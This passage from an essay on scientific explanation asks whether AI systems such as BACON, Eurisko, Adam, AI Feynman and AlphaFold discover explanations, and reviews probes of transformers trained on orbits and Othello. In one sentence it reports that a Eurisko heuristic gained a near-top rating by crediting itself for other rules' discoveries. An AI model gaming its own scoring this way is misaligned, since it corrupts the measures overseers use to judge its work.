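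Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, tried to make resistance to change measurable by splitting it in two. Internal variability is how far a model can change while its predictions stay the same. For a neural network, one could measure this by counting the different models that fit the data equally well, but Elton knew of no easy way to do so. External variability is how much a model must change to fit new data. Elton proposed measuring it by the length of the shortest program that turns the existing model into one that reproduces the new data. No general procedure can compute that length, so a tester would have to approximate it. The result would also depend on the choice of new data.

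Elton deliberately treats explanations and predictive models alike, as functions from inputs to outputs. The measures therefore apply to neural networks, but neither measure would distinguish an explanation of the seasons from an accurate calendar.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) offers a more compact definition. It scores an explanation E by

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc is accuracy and k is some measure of complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if it sits at a local maximum, so that every small modification lowers the score. If we take Acc to be the probability that E gives to the data, and k to be its length in bits, this is description length with the sign reversed. Deutsch might not welcome the result, since he rejects simplicity as a guide and points out that "Demeter did it" is both simple and easy to vary. But description length doesn't favour that theory either, because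 it leaves the record of temperatures as long as it was before.

A more serious difficulty is deciding which changes to allow. Elton concedes that enough additions and deletions can turn any explanation into any other, so the tester must use background knowledge to restrict the variants. Someone who knows no geometry would see the tilted-axis explanation as another story with a number that could be replaced, while a Greek priest might have found it unthinkable to swap Demeter for the god of war. The tester can write down the background knowledge in advance and require every variant to be consistent with it. This makes the procedure usable, but the verdict depends on the background chosen, and there is no agreed measure of how hard a change is.

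### Why this rather than that

In Bas van Fraassen's account, explanation is relative to a question of the form "why this rather than that?" The question has three parts: the fact to explain, the alternatives to it, and a relation that determines what counts as a relevant answer. For example, when a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton supposedly replied that banks were where the money was. This explained why he robbed banks rather than shops, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly.

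The alternatives can also determine whether an explanation exists at all. Suppose a mayor develops paresis, a brain disease that strikes a small proportion of people with untreated syphilis. Untreated syphilis explains why the mayor fell ill rather than a neighbour who never had syphilis, but not why the mayor fell ill rather than another untreated patient.

Kitcher and Salmon objected that van Fraassen puts no limits on the relation of relevance. We could define a relation that holds only between the craters on the Moon and the mayor's illness, and the craters would then explain the illness. In the same way, any truth could explain any other. Kitcher proposes keeping van Fraassen's analysis of questions and taking the standard of relevance from another account. This seems right, and it means an answer can fit the question exactly and still fail as an explanation.

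A tester can ask an AI system about the same fact twice, each time contrasting it with a different alternative. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) suggests such pairs of questions. If asked why patient A rather than patient B improved on a treatment, the system should cite a difference between the patients. If asked why one patient improved on treatment A rather than treatment B, it should cite a difference between the treatments. A system that gives the same paragraph about the drug both times has not answered both questions. The test should also include questions that rest on a mistake, such as why the Earth is closest to the Sun in July rather than January. The Earth is closest in January, so a good answer corrects the question.

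### Understanding as a skill

*Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) restates Henk de Regt's view that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with the evidence and is consistent. A theory is intelligible to scientists if it has qualities that help them use it. A sufficient sign of this is that they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who grasps that a gas consists of moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because the molecules hit the walls harder and more often. De Regt thinks science needs this skill because a theory does not specify how to apply it, so someone has to judge which simplifications will work.

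Intelligibility depends on training and habit, but De Regt and colleagues argue that it is more than preference, because anyone can test whether particular scientists can foresee a theory's consequences. They revised the account after comparing nine disciplines. Neuroscientists, for instance, often build models with hardly any fundamental theory, so the proposed version requires an intelligible representation instead of an intelligible theory.

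Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, applied de Regt's earlier work to machines. They imagined an oracle that correctly predicts every experiment, and argued that scientists would still want to understand how the predictions arise. From the literature and accounts from dozens of scientists, they collected cases in which computers had helped people to understand something new, but found none in which the computer itself had gained the understanding.

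Krenn and colleagues give two conditions, each sufficient in their view. A machine has understood a theory if it can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact computation and use them in a new context, or if it can pass its understanding on to a human expert. In their proposed test, a teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student, and a referee then questions them separately. The teacher passes if the referee cannot detect a difference in quality between the teacher's explanations and the student's across various contexts.

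Barman and colleagues, who include de Regt, point out that a good teacher may fail this test because the student learns badly, and that a teacher and student who are equally wrong may pass it. The result also depends on the referee and on what counts as a suitable range of contexts. Barman and colleagues would instead examine the student before and after the lesson, with different questions on the same material, and examine the teacher separately.

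Their own framework judges understanding by behaviour alone and treats it as a matter of degree. It uses three kinds of question:

- What-questions ask for information, such as the charge of the electron.
- Why-questions ask for an explanation.
- What-if questions ask how things would differ under other conditions, such as what happens to a weight bouncing on a spring if the spring is stiffer, or if it breaks.

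Barman and colleagues want to combine such tests into a Scientific Understanding Benchmark. Experts in each field would write the questions, keep the answers off the internet and decide how much each question counts towards the score. They also suggest including what-if questions that nobody can answer yet and marking them once later discoveries supply the answers. Correct answers to these would be better evidence of explanatory capability than any exam on known physics.

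The 2024 paper proposes a design and reports no scores. Brain Inspired's notes for its November 2025 podcast episode, *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, still describe the group as having begun to work on whether such a benchmark is possible.

Both proposals must account for how quickly computers calculate. People need a feel for a theory because they calculate slowly. A program could answer a thousand questions about springs by simulating each one, and it would get full marks on the what-if questions in a behavioural score. Those answers would not be evidence of understanding under Krenn and colleagues' first condition, because the program computed every one. A tester could limit computing time, but a trained network can give quick approximate answers without any theory, so speed doesn't prove insight either. Asking the system which features of the spring make no difference, and why, would be more informative.

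### One birth ratio, several verdicts

Kitcher describes a city whose hospitals, over a century, record about 1.04 boys for every girl. He prefers to explain this ratio with an argument from evolution rather than by tracing every conception and pregnancy. Natural selection pushes a species like ours towards equal numbers of males and females at reproductive age, and since more boys than girls die before then, more boys must be born.

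On Salmon's account, tracing the processes that produced the births explains the ratio, and the evolutionary argument leaves those processes out. Kitcher's account favours the evolutionary argument, because the same pattern covers other large populations. Deutsch's criterion also favours it, because replacing one sperm with another anywhere in the record would hardly change the ratio, whereas without the boys' higher mortality the argument would predict equal births. De Regt's criterion probably does too, since a biologist can see without calculating that higher mortality among boys should favour more male births, and nobody could see that in a record of a million conceptions. The evolutionary argument can also count as an explanation on Woodward's causal account, if it correctly describes how the ratio would respond to a change in mortality.

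For van Fraassen, whether the evolutionary argument explains the births depends on the question. It explains why the ratio of boys to girls is near 1.04 rather than 1. In a year with 10,000 births, that ratio implies about 5,098 boys. If the hospitals recorded 5,150, the argument could not explain the extra 52, which are well within chance variation. Only the detailed record could show how they came about.

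## The record of automated discovery programs

Since the 1960s, researchers have written programs that propose laws, concepts and hypotheses, and some have rediscovered results that made human scientists famous. A rediscovery is evidence of explanatory capability only to the extent that the program itself produced the result. Its builders already knew the answer and may have supplied much of it without meaning to.

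### BACON and the planets

Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues began developing a series of programs called BACON in the late 1970s. BACON takes a table of measurements and looks for a combination of the columns that stays constant. Alai (2004), in *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism*, lists the rules of thumb, or heuristics, that guide the first version:

- If a term has the same value in every row, treat it as a constant.
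- If two terms are linearly related, treat that relation as a law.
- If one term rises as another falls, compute their product.
- If two terms rise together, compute their ratio.

Miller and Banerjee (2025), in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, demonstrate these rules on three invented planets. The program receives only the distances D and periods P, and computes the other columns itself.

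| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D²/P² | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 0.111 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. (Multiplying D/P by P would only give back D, and the program discards terms it already has.) D²/P rises with P, so the program divides by P and gets D²/P². That falls as D rises, so the program multiplies by D and finds that D³/P² is 1 for every planet, which is Kepler's third law.

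Heeffer notes in *Models of Scientific Discovery* that BACON's builders admitted contriving these numbers to fit the law exactly. Real measurements never give a perfectly constant column, so Miller and Banerjee's version accepts a column if every value lies within a chosen percentage of the average. A later version of the original program, BACON.3, found the law from figures for the six planets that Kepler knew. Langley reports in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* that the program also found versions of Ohm's law, Coulomb's law and the ideal gas law, and that it could identify and ignore irrelevant variables.

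The builders claimed little explanatory power for Kepler's law. In *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981) write that people regard it as a description, and like Freeborn they treat the difference between describing and explaining as one of degree. They suggest that a law seems more explanatory when it introduces a property that nobody can compute directly from the data. Anyone can calculate P²/D³ from two measurements, but somebody has to postulate that bodies have mass before anyone can work out its values.

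BACON.4 was able to postulate such properties. Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983), in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, describe how it could reach the law that the chemist Joseph Black found around 1760 for the temperature f of a mixture of two liquids:

f = (c₁m₁t₁ + c₂m₂t₂) / (c₁m₁ + c₂m₂)

The program receives the masses m, the starting temperatures t, the final temperature and the names of the liquids. When it finds that the final temperature depends on the liquid used, it assigns a number c to each name. Black called this number specific heat. A kilogram of water at 80 degrees mixed with a kilogram of mercury at 20 degrees ends up at about 78 degrees, because mercury's specific heat is only about 3 per cent of water's.

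Alai compares BACON.4's new property, c (specific heat), to the "sleep-inducing virtue" said to explain why opium makes people sleep, because the program identifies c only by the effect it is supposed to explain. The comparison seems too harsh because, unlike the sleep-inducing virtue, c predicts further results. The values found by mixing mercury with water and alcohol with water predict the result of mixing mercury with alcohol. But Alai is right that BACON.4 had no account of what specific heat is. People supplied the interpretation that the equation describes a conserved quantity of heat.

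### Who chose the columns

In the best-known criticism of BACON, *High-level perception, representation, and analogy* (1992), Chalmers, French and Hofstadter argue that the program leaves out the process by which people make sense of complex data. BACON.1 received only two columns of data, both relevant, whereas Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways of interpreting them. Chalmers and colleagues also reject the defence that a separate module could prepare the data, because they think that perceiving a situation and reasoning about it are inseparable even in principle.

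Heeffer's historical work adds detail to this criticism. For the real planets, BACON.3 received each planet's angle as seen from the Sun. Nobody could measure that angle from the Earth without first adopting a model in which the planets circle the Sun, and Heeffer found no table of these angles in the book where Kepler announced the law. BACON.4 needed its builders to tell it to examine sines before it could find the law of refraction, which relates the sines of the angles at which light enters and leaves a surface.

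The data that earlier scientists actually had could have led the program elsewhere. In the second century Ptolemy tabulated how light bends on passing from air into water. Heeffer found that a quadratic fits the table perfectly. With i for the angle of incidence and r for the angle of refraction, both in degrees, it is

r = 0.825i − 0.0025i²

The fit is perfect because each step in the table is exactly half a degree smaller than the one before. Somebody had evidently smoothed the figures, a common practice in ancient astronomy. A program that fitted them would have found the smoothing rule instead of the law of refraction.

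STAHL, a related program for chemistry, infers what substances are made of from descriptions of reactions, and its results also depend on how people describe the data. Eighteenth-century chemists who believed in phlogiston, a supposed substance released in burning, said that charcoal turns into phlogiston and ash. Alai recounts that STAHL concluded from reactions described this way that charcoal is made of phlogiston and ash. It produced the modern compositions when given the descriptions of Lavoisier's followers. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) makes the same criticism of most AI scientists, saying that these systems receive a representation that already contains the basic terms of the final theory.

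BACON's developers had answered much of this before 1992. Bradshaw and colleagues said they were mainly modelling the path from given data to laws, and that gathering data and inventing instruments were other parts of discovery. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987), Simon treats finding problems and representations as further searches of the same general kind. He also notes that discovery needs suitable data, just as a recipe for rabbit stew begins with catching the rabbit. Simon and Deepak Kulkarni then built KEKADA, a program that models how a biochemist chooses experiments (Downes, *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, 1990).

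Simon's side also had evidence that finding a law in prepared data is not trivial. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1990) gave 14 people the planetary distances and periods without saying what the numbers were. Four found Kepler's law, using heuristics like BACON's, and a fifth came close. But the result also supports the critics. Kepler had the necessary data for seventeen years before he found the law. If four of 14 people can find it in a laboratory from two columns of numbers, much of Kepler's difficulty probably lay in arriving at those two columns.

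The heuristics also carried information about the answer. Heeffer points out that the three invented planets fit another formula exactly:

P = 11D²/60 + 17D/12 − 0.6

At a distance of 16, the rival formula gives a period of 69, while Kepler's law gives 64. The rival's fit is unimpressive, since a formula with three adjustable constants can pass through any three such points. But BACON.1 did not test the rival and reject it. The program's rules multiply and divide columns, which leads naturally to laws like Kepler's, and Bradshaw and colleagues acknowledge that they debugged the early versions mainly on the laws of Kepler, Ohm and Snell. This inductive bias suits much of classical physics, but the people who chose it knew which laws they wanted the program to find.

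### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat's program AM, from the mid-1970s, started from elementary concepts instead of measurements. It had about a hundred of them, mostly about sets, and some 250 heuristics for modifying them and judging which results were interesting. Lenat and Harris (1977) describe AM as a rule-guided search controlled by an agenda of promising questions. It arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes, none of which were among its starting concepts, and conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way.

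Lenat and John Seely Brown (1984) later explained this success in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program and made new concepts by altering the code. For example, a few symbols of Lisp can define two lists as equal if their first items are equal and the remaining lists are equal. If AM deletes the condition on the first items, the definition holds for any two lists of the same length, and the idea of "same length" leads easily to the idea of number.

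Small changes to AM's Lisp code often produced meaningful mathematics because mathematical ideas had shaped Lisp from the start. In a different notation, deleting a few symbols would usually produce nonsense. Lenat, who built AM, and Brown therefore credited much of the program's success to the match between Lisp and mathematics.

Eurisko, AM's successor, was supposed to improve its own heuristics by the same method. At first this mostly failed, because a heuristic such as "look at extreme cases" took a long piece of Lisp to write, and random changes to it almost always made it useless. Lenat then designed a richer vocabulary in which heuristics, too, were short, so that small changes again made sense. Eurisko went on to have some striking successes, including helping Lenat win a national tournament of a naval war game in 1981 with an unorthodox fleet. Lenat attributed the win about 60 per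 cent to the human and 40 per cent to the program. He also reported that one new heuristic achieved nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable.

### Adam's experiments on yeast

The programs discussed so far worked on data or definitions that people gave them. Adam, a robot that Ross King and colleagues described in *The Automation of Science* (2009), also ran experiments. Biologists knew that enzymes must be responsible for certain chemical reactions in yeast cells, but they did not know which genes encoded some of those enzymes. Adam proposed candidate genes and tested them.

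The proposals came from a logical model of yeast metabolism and from databases of genes in other organisms. If another species makes the enzyme from a known gene, a similar gene in yeast is a candidate. Adam then grew yeast strains that lacked the candidate gene, with and without particular nutrients, and compared their growth curves with those of normal yeast. It chose experiments to discriminate among hypotheses and revised their probabilities afterwards, in the terms of King's *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*.

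Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. King and colleagues reported that the experiments supported 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence. For one enzyme, they purified the proteins made from three candidate genes and confirmed the result by hand. They searched the literature and found strong existing evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses. Adam's database had been incomplete, so these six served as an unplanned check on the method.

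Adam's confirmed hypotheses are better evidence than a rediscovery, because its builders did not know the answers and deleting a gene is an intervention. Each confirmed hypothesis also fills a gap in an account of how yeast makes its chemicals. However, people chose the form of the hypotheses, which all stated that some gene encodes some enzyme. The builders also supplied the model of metabolism, the idea of looking for similar genes and the kind of experiment. Adam could identify missing parts of a mechanism but could not propose a new kind of mechanism.

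### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression is a computer search for a formula that fits data. BACON is an early example, though most later programs search far more widely and depend less on hand-written rules. Eureqa, a later program, grew out of work by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson (2009). They filmed pendulums and oscillating carts and gave the measured motions to a program that starts with random formulas, keeps those that score well, and combines or alters them to make the next generation.

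Schmidt and Lipson were looking for quantities that stay constant during motion. The difficulty is that many constants are worthless. For example, sin²θ + cos²θ equals 1 for any angle θ, whatever the pendulum does. They therefore required a formula to predict how one variable changes as another changes. A frictionless pendulum of length L that swings through an angle θ at angular speed ω obeys

½ω² − (g/L) cos θ = constant

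where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It follows that a small change in θ alters ω by −(g/L) sin θ / ω times as much, and the program can check this against the film. The expression sin²θ + cos²θ fails because it predicts nothing about ω.

The formula above is the pendulum's energy, up to a constant factor. Eureqa's predecessor found energy laws like it when given positions and speeds, and equations of motion when given accelerations as well. Communications of the ACM reports that the program needed some indication of which variables to consider, and quotes Lipson's view that all laws of nature are essentially laws of conservation and symmetry. So the builders had decided what a law would look like, and a physicist had to recognise energy in the program's short list of formulas.

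AI Feynman (2020), by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark, adds several tricks that physicists use. It fits a neural network to the data and tests the network for symmetries, such as whether the output depends only on the difference between two inputs. If so, it can simplify the problem by replacing the two inputs with their difference. Udrescu and Tegmark tested the program on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. It recovered all 100, while Eureqa recovered 71. On 20 harder equations, it recovered 18 and Eureqa 3.

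For each equation, the program received a table computed from that equation, with a column for every variable in it and the unit of each. This is a lot of help, as Kepler's law shows. Suppose a program receives a planet's period P, its distance a, the star's mass M and the gravitational constant G, which has units of cubic metres per kilogram per second squared. The only way to combine a, M and G into a time squared is a³/(GM), so the law has to be

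P² = C × a³ / (GM)

and a single planet is enough to show that the number C is about 39.5. The program would hardly need to search at all. The difficult part was discovering that M and G belong in the table, and whoever prepared the table had already done it.

Noise and a shortage of data make the task harder. Miller and Banerjee compared their version of BACON with PySR, a widely used modern program, on the ideal gas law and Ohm's law with random errors added to the data. Given 27 data points, PySR found the right form of Ohm's law only without noise. On the gas law, PySR matched the noisy measurements more closely, but BACON came about ten times closer to the true values. Miller and Banerjee attribute this to overfitting by PySR, and report that PySR does better on larger and more complicated data sets. They counted BACON as successful if any combination of its settings produced the correct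 law, but someone searching for an unknown law would not know which combination to believe.

### Adding theory to the search

AI Descartes, which Cristina Cornelio and colleagues described in 2023, uses background theory to choose among formulas that fit about equally well. Symbolic regression generates the formulas, and an automated reasoning program then checks whether each one follows from axioms supplied by the user. If a formula does not follow exactly, the program measures how far it is from the formula that does.

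One of their cases was Kepler's third law. For two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance d, the axioms included the following:

- Gravity pulls them together with force G m₁m₂/d².
- The second body circles their common centre of mass at a distance d₂, where d₂ = d × m₁/(m₁ + m₂).
- Staying on that circle with period P requires a force m₂d₂(2π/P)².

Setting the two forces equal and cancelling m₁ and m₂ gives Newton's formula again, now in standard units:

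P² = 4π²d³ / (G(m₁ + m₂))

The search proposed a formula for the Solar System data that contained d³ and a fitted constant but no masses. This formula cannot be derived exactly from the axioms, but it closely approximates the derivable one over the range of the planets. For data on pairs of stars, where both masses matter, one candidate divided d³ by almost exactly m₁ + m₂. The reasoning step therefore provided a basis for preferring some well-fitting formulas over others.

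AI Descartes comes closer than any program above to what Hempel and Oppenheim required, because its output can include a derivation from laws. But the user supplied those laws, including the one that explains Kepler's law, Newton's law of gravitation. The system assumes that the background theory is correct and complete, so it can show that a new formula follows from a known theory. A failure to derive a well-supported formula may suggest that the theory lacks something, but it doesn't identify what is missing.

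Pablo Lemos and colleagues came closer to Newton's achievement in *Rediscovering Orbital Mechanics with Machine Learning* (2022). They trained a neural network on about thirty years of positions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. The network computed a force between each pair of bodies and used these forces to predict the bodies' accelerations. Symbolic regression then searched for a formula that reproduced the network's forces, and found one equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation. The method also estimated the bodies' masses, which the researchers had not supplied.

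Lemos and colleagues state that they built their network so that its forces did not depend on where in space the system was or which way it faced. The forces also obeyed Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, and his third law, that two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other. Together, these two laws mean that the ratio of two bodies' accelerations gives the inverse ratio of their masses. Before it saw any data, the network therefore had a mass value to learn for each body and a rule for how mass affects motion. The transformers that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits had no such laws built in.

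The three routes to Kepler's law differ most in their treatment of mass. BACON.1 found a rule that doesn't include mass. AI Descartes received the masses as data columns and their role as axioms. The network of Lemos and colleagues received the concept of mass but had to find its values and the law of force. That is a real discovery from data, larger than BACON.1's, but Newton also had to work out the concept of mass and the laws of motion.

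### AlphaFold and the folding of proteins

Shalyt, Regev et al. (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, point out that the most visible AI work in physics has moved from explicit formulas to accurate predictors that don't provide them. Their leading example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does.

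AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's amino acid sequence and similar sequences from other organisms as input. If two positions in the chain tend to change together as the protein evolves, they probably touch in the folded protein. Biologists developed this idea long before AlphaFold. DeepMind trained the network on roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had determined over half a century. In a blind test in 2020, its typical error in placing the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

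News reports often said that AlphaFold had solved the protein-folding problem. Peter Moore and colleagues objected in a 2022 letter to *Science*, *The Protein-Folding Problem: Not Yet Solved*. For many biologists, the problem includes why a sequence produces a particular shape and how the chain folds into it, and a predicted structure doesn't explain either.

Carlos Outeiral and colleagues (2022) tested whether structure predictors had learned anything about how proteins fold. They compared the series of intermediate shapes produced by AlphaFold 2 and seven other programs with experimental data on folding. The programs predicted folding pathways less accurately than a simple rule based on features such as chain length. Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters (2022) gave AlphaFold sequences with mutations that experiments had shown to disrupt the fold. AlphaFold still predicted the normal shape. They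 tested only a few proteins, but the failure is what one would expect from a system that recognises which family a sequence belongs to.

James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov (2022), however, gave AlphaFold candidate structures without the evolutionarily related sequences, and found that it could tell accurate structures from inaccurate ones very well. They proposed that it had learned an approximation to the energy that determines which shapes are stable, and that it uses the related sequences to find the right region to search. If so, the network contains part of the reason why proteins have the shapes they do. It would still not explain how a protein folds, because knowing which shapes are stable does not show how the chain reaches them. AlphaFold also does not state the energy function in a form that a biologist could examine.

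### Auditing what people supplied

A claim that a system has discovered an explanation should come with a record of what people contributed. The programs above suggest what to look for:

- who chose the problem, and whether that person already knew the answer
- who chose the variables and removed the irrelevant ones
- which concepts, laws or symmetries the notation, rules or network already contained
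- who selected or cleaned the data
- who adjusted the settings and chose the final result from the system's outputs

A tester can rerun these programs with some of the help removed. BACON's users could add columns for the planets' colours and diameters, or replace the angles seen from the Sun with angles seen from the Earth. AI Feynman's users could leave out the units or one of the variables. Removing Newton's third law from the network of Lemos and colleagues would show how much the result depended on it. A system that still finds the law deserves more credit, and if it fails, the tester learns which help mattered.

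Recent systems need the same audit. King notes that people generally supply a predictive model's problem, representation, training data and measure of success. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examine several newer successes and find that people likewise specified the problem, provided the data and set the criteria for success. In one of these cases, a system built on language models proposed a drug candidate for an eye disease. Bisht and colleagues do not dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics, where a program can check a proof within seconds.

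The audit should not require a system to start from nothing, because no scientist does. Kepler used Copernicus's arrangement of the planets and Brahe's observations, and Newton built on Kepler's laws. Simon argued that an explanation of any discovery must take all earlier work as given and account only for the next step. By this standard, BACON took a small step, Adam took several small steps that were new, and the network of Lemos and colleagues took a large step that Newton had already taken.

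## Experiments on networks trained only to predict

Most current AI systems are large networks that learn to predict the next item in a sequence without being told which variables to use, as the discovery programs were. The hope is that a network will learn the causes behind the sequence because knowing them makes prediction easier. Planetary orbits are a convenient test because physicists already know which law the network should find.

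### Predicting orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets and a star of between half and five solar masses. They recorded only positions, at intervals of a week or six months, and divided each axis into 7,000 bins so that every position became a pair of symbols. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones.

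The predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on held-out systems. R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect. Compared with the squared error of a forecast that leaves each planet where it was, the squared error of the predictions was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

Under Newton's laws, the next position follows from the state of the system, which consists of the bodies' masses and their relative positions and velocities. The network might have based its predictions on this state, or it might have continued the curve in some other way, as one can with Kepler's ellipses.

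### The inductive bias probe

To find out, Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe. The experimenter fine-tunes the network, training it further on a small new dataset, and repeats this with many different tasks whose right answers depend only on the state. If the network's inductive bias follows the state, the network should treat two inputs alike whenever they lead to the same state, whatever the task.

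When the answers are 0 or 1, the probe has two measures:

- Respecting state is how often the network gives the same answer to two inputs in the same state.
- Distinguishing state is how often it gives different answers to two inputs in different states.

For example, suppose a counter starts on the first square of a row. The sequences "right" and "right, wait" leave it on square 2, while "right, right" and "right, right, wait" leave it on square 3. The experimenter gives each square a label of 0 or 1, fine-tunes a copy of the network on other labelled sequences, and has the copy predict the labels of these four. The experimenter does this once for each of the four ways to label squares 2 and 3. That gives 8 comparisons between sequences that end on the same square and 16 between sequences that end on different squares.

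| How the learner answers | Same square, same answer | Different squares, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| By the square | 8 of 8 | 8 of 16 |
| By whether the sequence ends in "wait" | 4 of 8 | 4 of 16 |
| Always 0 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 16 |

The second row assumes that the learner's two answers also go through all four combinations. The best possible score in the last column is one half, because the two squares have the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The learner that always answers 0 shows why the probe needs both measures.

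For orbits, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of the network, each on 100 examples of a different simple numerical function of the state. They compared the answers with those of an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

### A different force law for each sample

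Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet in the Solar System, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression to find a formula relating the network's predictions to the two masses and the distance. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², but when they repeated the search on five samples of systems, they got five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same search found the correct law every time when they applied it to an oracle that based its predictions on the two most similar known states.

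Symbolic regression returns its best formula however badly that formula fits, so the five formulas suggest that the predictions followed no simple law, but not that the network contained five laws. The oracle had an advantage over the network because it was given the masses. A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could not have worked out that mass from positions.

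Vafa and colleagues partly compensated for this by including two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal both masses. The search then returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong. When they gave three language models from 2025 the positions and a few true forces, most of the estimates were poor. But they did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, and much stronger models now exist.

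### Othello

The same problem appeared in the board game Othello, in which players place discs on 64 squares and a move can turn over the opponent's discs. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on lists of moves from 20 million games, without showing them the board. The transformer's top prediction for the next move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time, which seems to require tracking where the discs are.

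On the inductive bias probe, the transformer scored 0.70 for respecting the state of the board and 0.62 for distinguishing between boards. An identical network that had not been trained on games scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on games had therefore made the transformer more likely to treat different boards as the same. It did this more often when the boards allowed the same next moves, scoring 0.46 for distinguishing them, compared with 0.63 for boards that allowed different moves. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the network often keeps just enough information about the board to identify legal moves. That can be only part of the explanation, because the network also often treated boards with different legal moves as the same.

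The network did contain useful information about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to identify which player had more discs, it was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the network without training on games. A network can contain useful information about the state without relying on it consistently when it learns something new.

### A Newtonian network that predicts worse

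Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to the design of the experiment. Because each bin was a separate symbol, the network started with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues searched the released network's internal representation of the symbols for a direction that matched the true coordinate. The best match had an R² of only about 0.86, and it is hard to calculate a force from distances that inaccurate.

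They therefore trained new transformers on coordinates written as ordinary numbers. Small errors then accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this, because the networks learned to predict from imperfect inputs. With both changes, the networks predicted better than ones that used bins.

Accurate prediction still did not produce Newton's account. Whether a network learned it depended on how many past positions the network was given. Liu and colleagues looked for physical quantities in the activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. They used a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations with weights chosen to match the quantity as closely as possible.

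| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A network given only two positions seemed to calculate a force and take one step forward. One given 100 seemed to fit an ellipse and continue along it. The networks with longer contexts were less Newtonian but predicted better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, because fitting a curve to many points averages out errors in the individual positions, while calculating a force from two points does not.

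*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and Ahn, 2025) argues more generally that ordinary training to predict the next item gives a transformer no particular incentive to compress the past into a compact state. Restricting the network to two positions forces a similar compression.

That restriction also tells the network something about physics. If Δt is the time between observations and a is the acceleration, then for short steps

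next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a × Δt²

The first two terms give the position the planet would have if it kept its velocity. A network that predicts accurately from two positions must therefore calculate the acceleration or something equivalent. The researchers chose two positions because they knew that Newton's laws have this form. Lemos and colleagues gave their network much more help by building in Newton's second and third laws, but the choice of two positions still belongs in an audit of what people supplied.

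Every simulation also used the same central mass, so the force per unit of the planet's mass depended only on the planet's position. A network that did not represent the star's mass could therefore calculate this force perfectly. The experiment does not show what either network would predict for a star twice as heavy, the case that distinguishes Newton's formula from Kepler's rule.

### Whether fine-tuning erases what it tests

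A second reply accepts the original network but criticises the test. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and argued, in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, that fine-tuning had destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They first froze the trained network's parameters and used a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training range, the readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. The correlation was only 0.45 when they applied a linear probe directly to the positions, so much of the accuracy came from the network's processing. After they fully fine-tuned the network on force, the correlation was 0.05.

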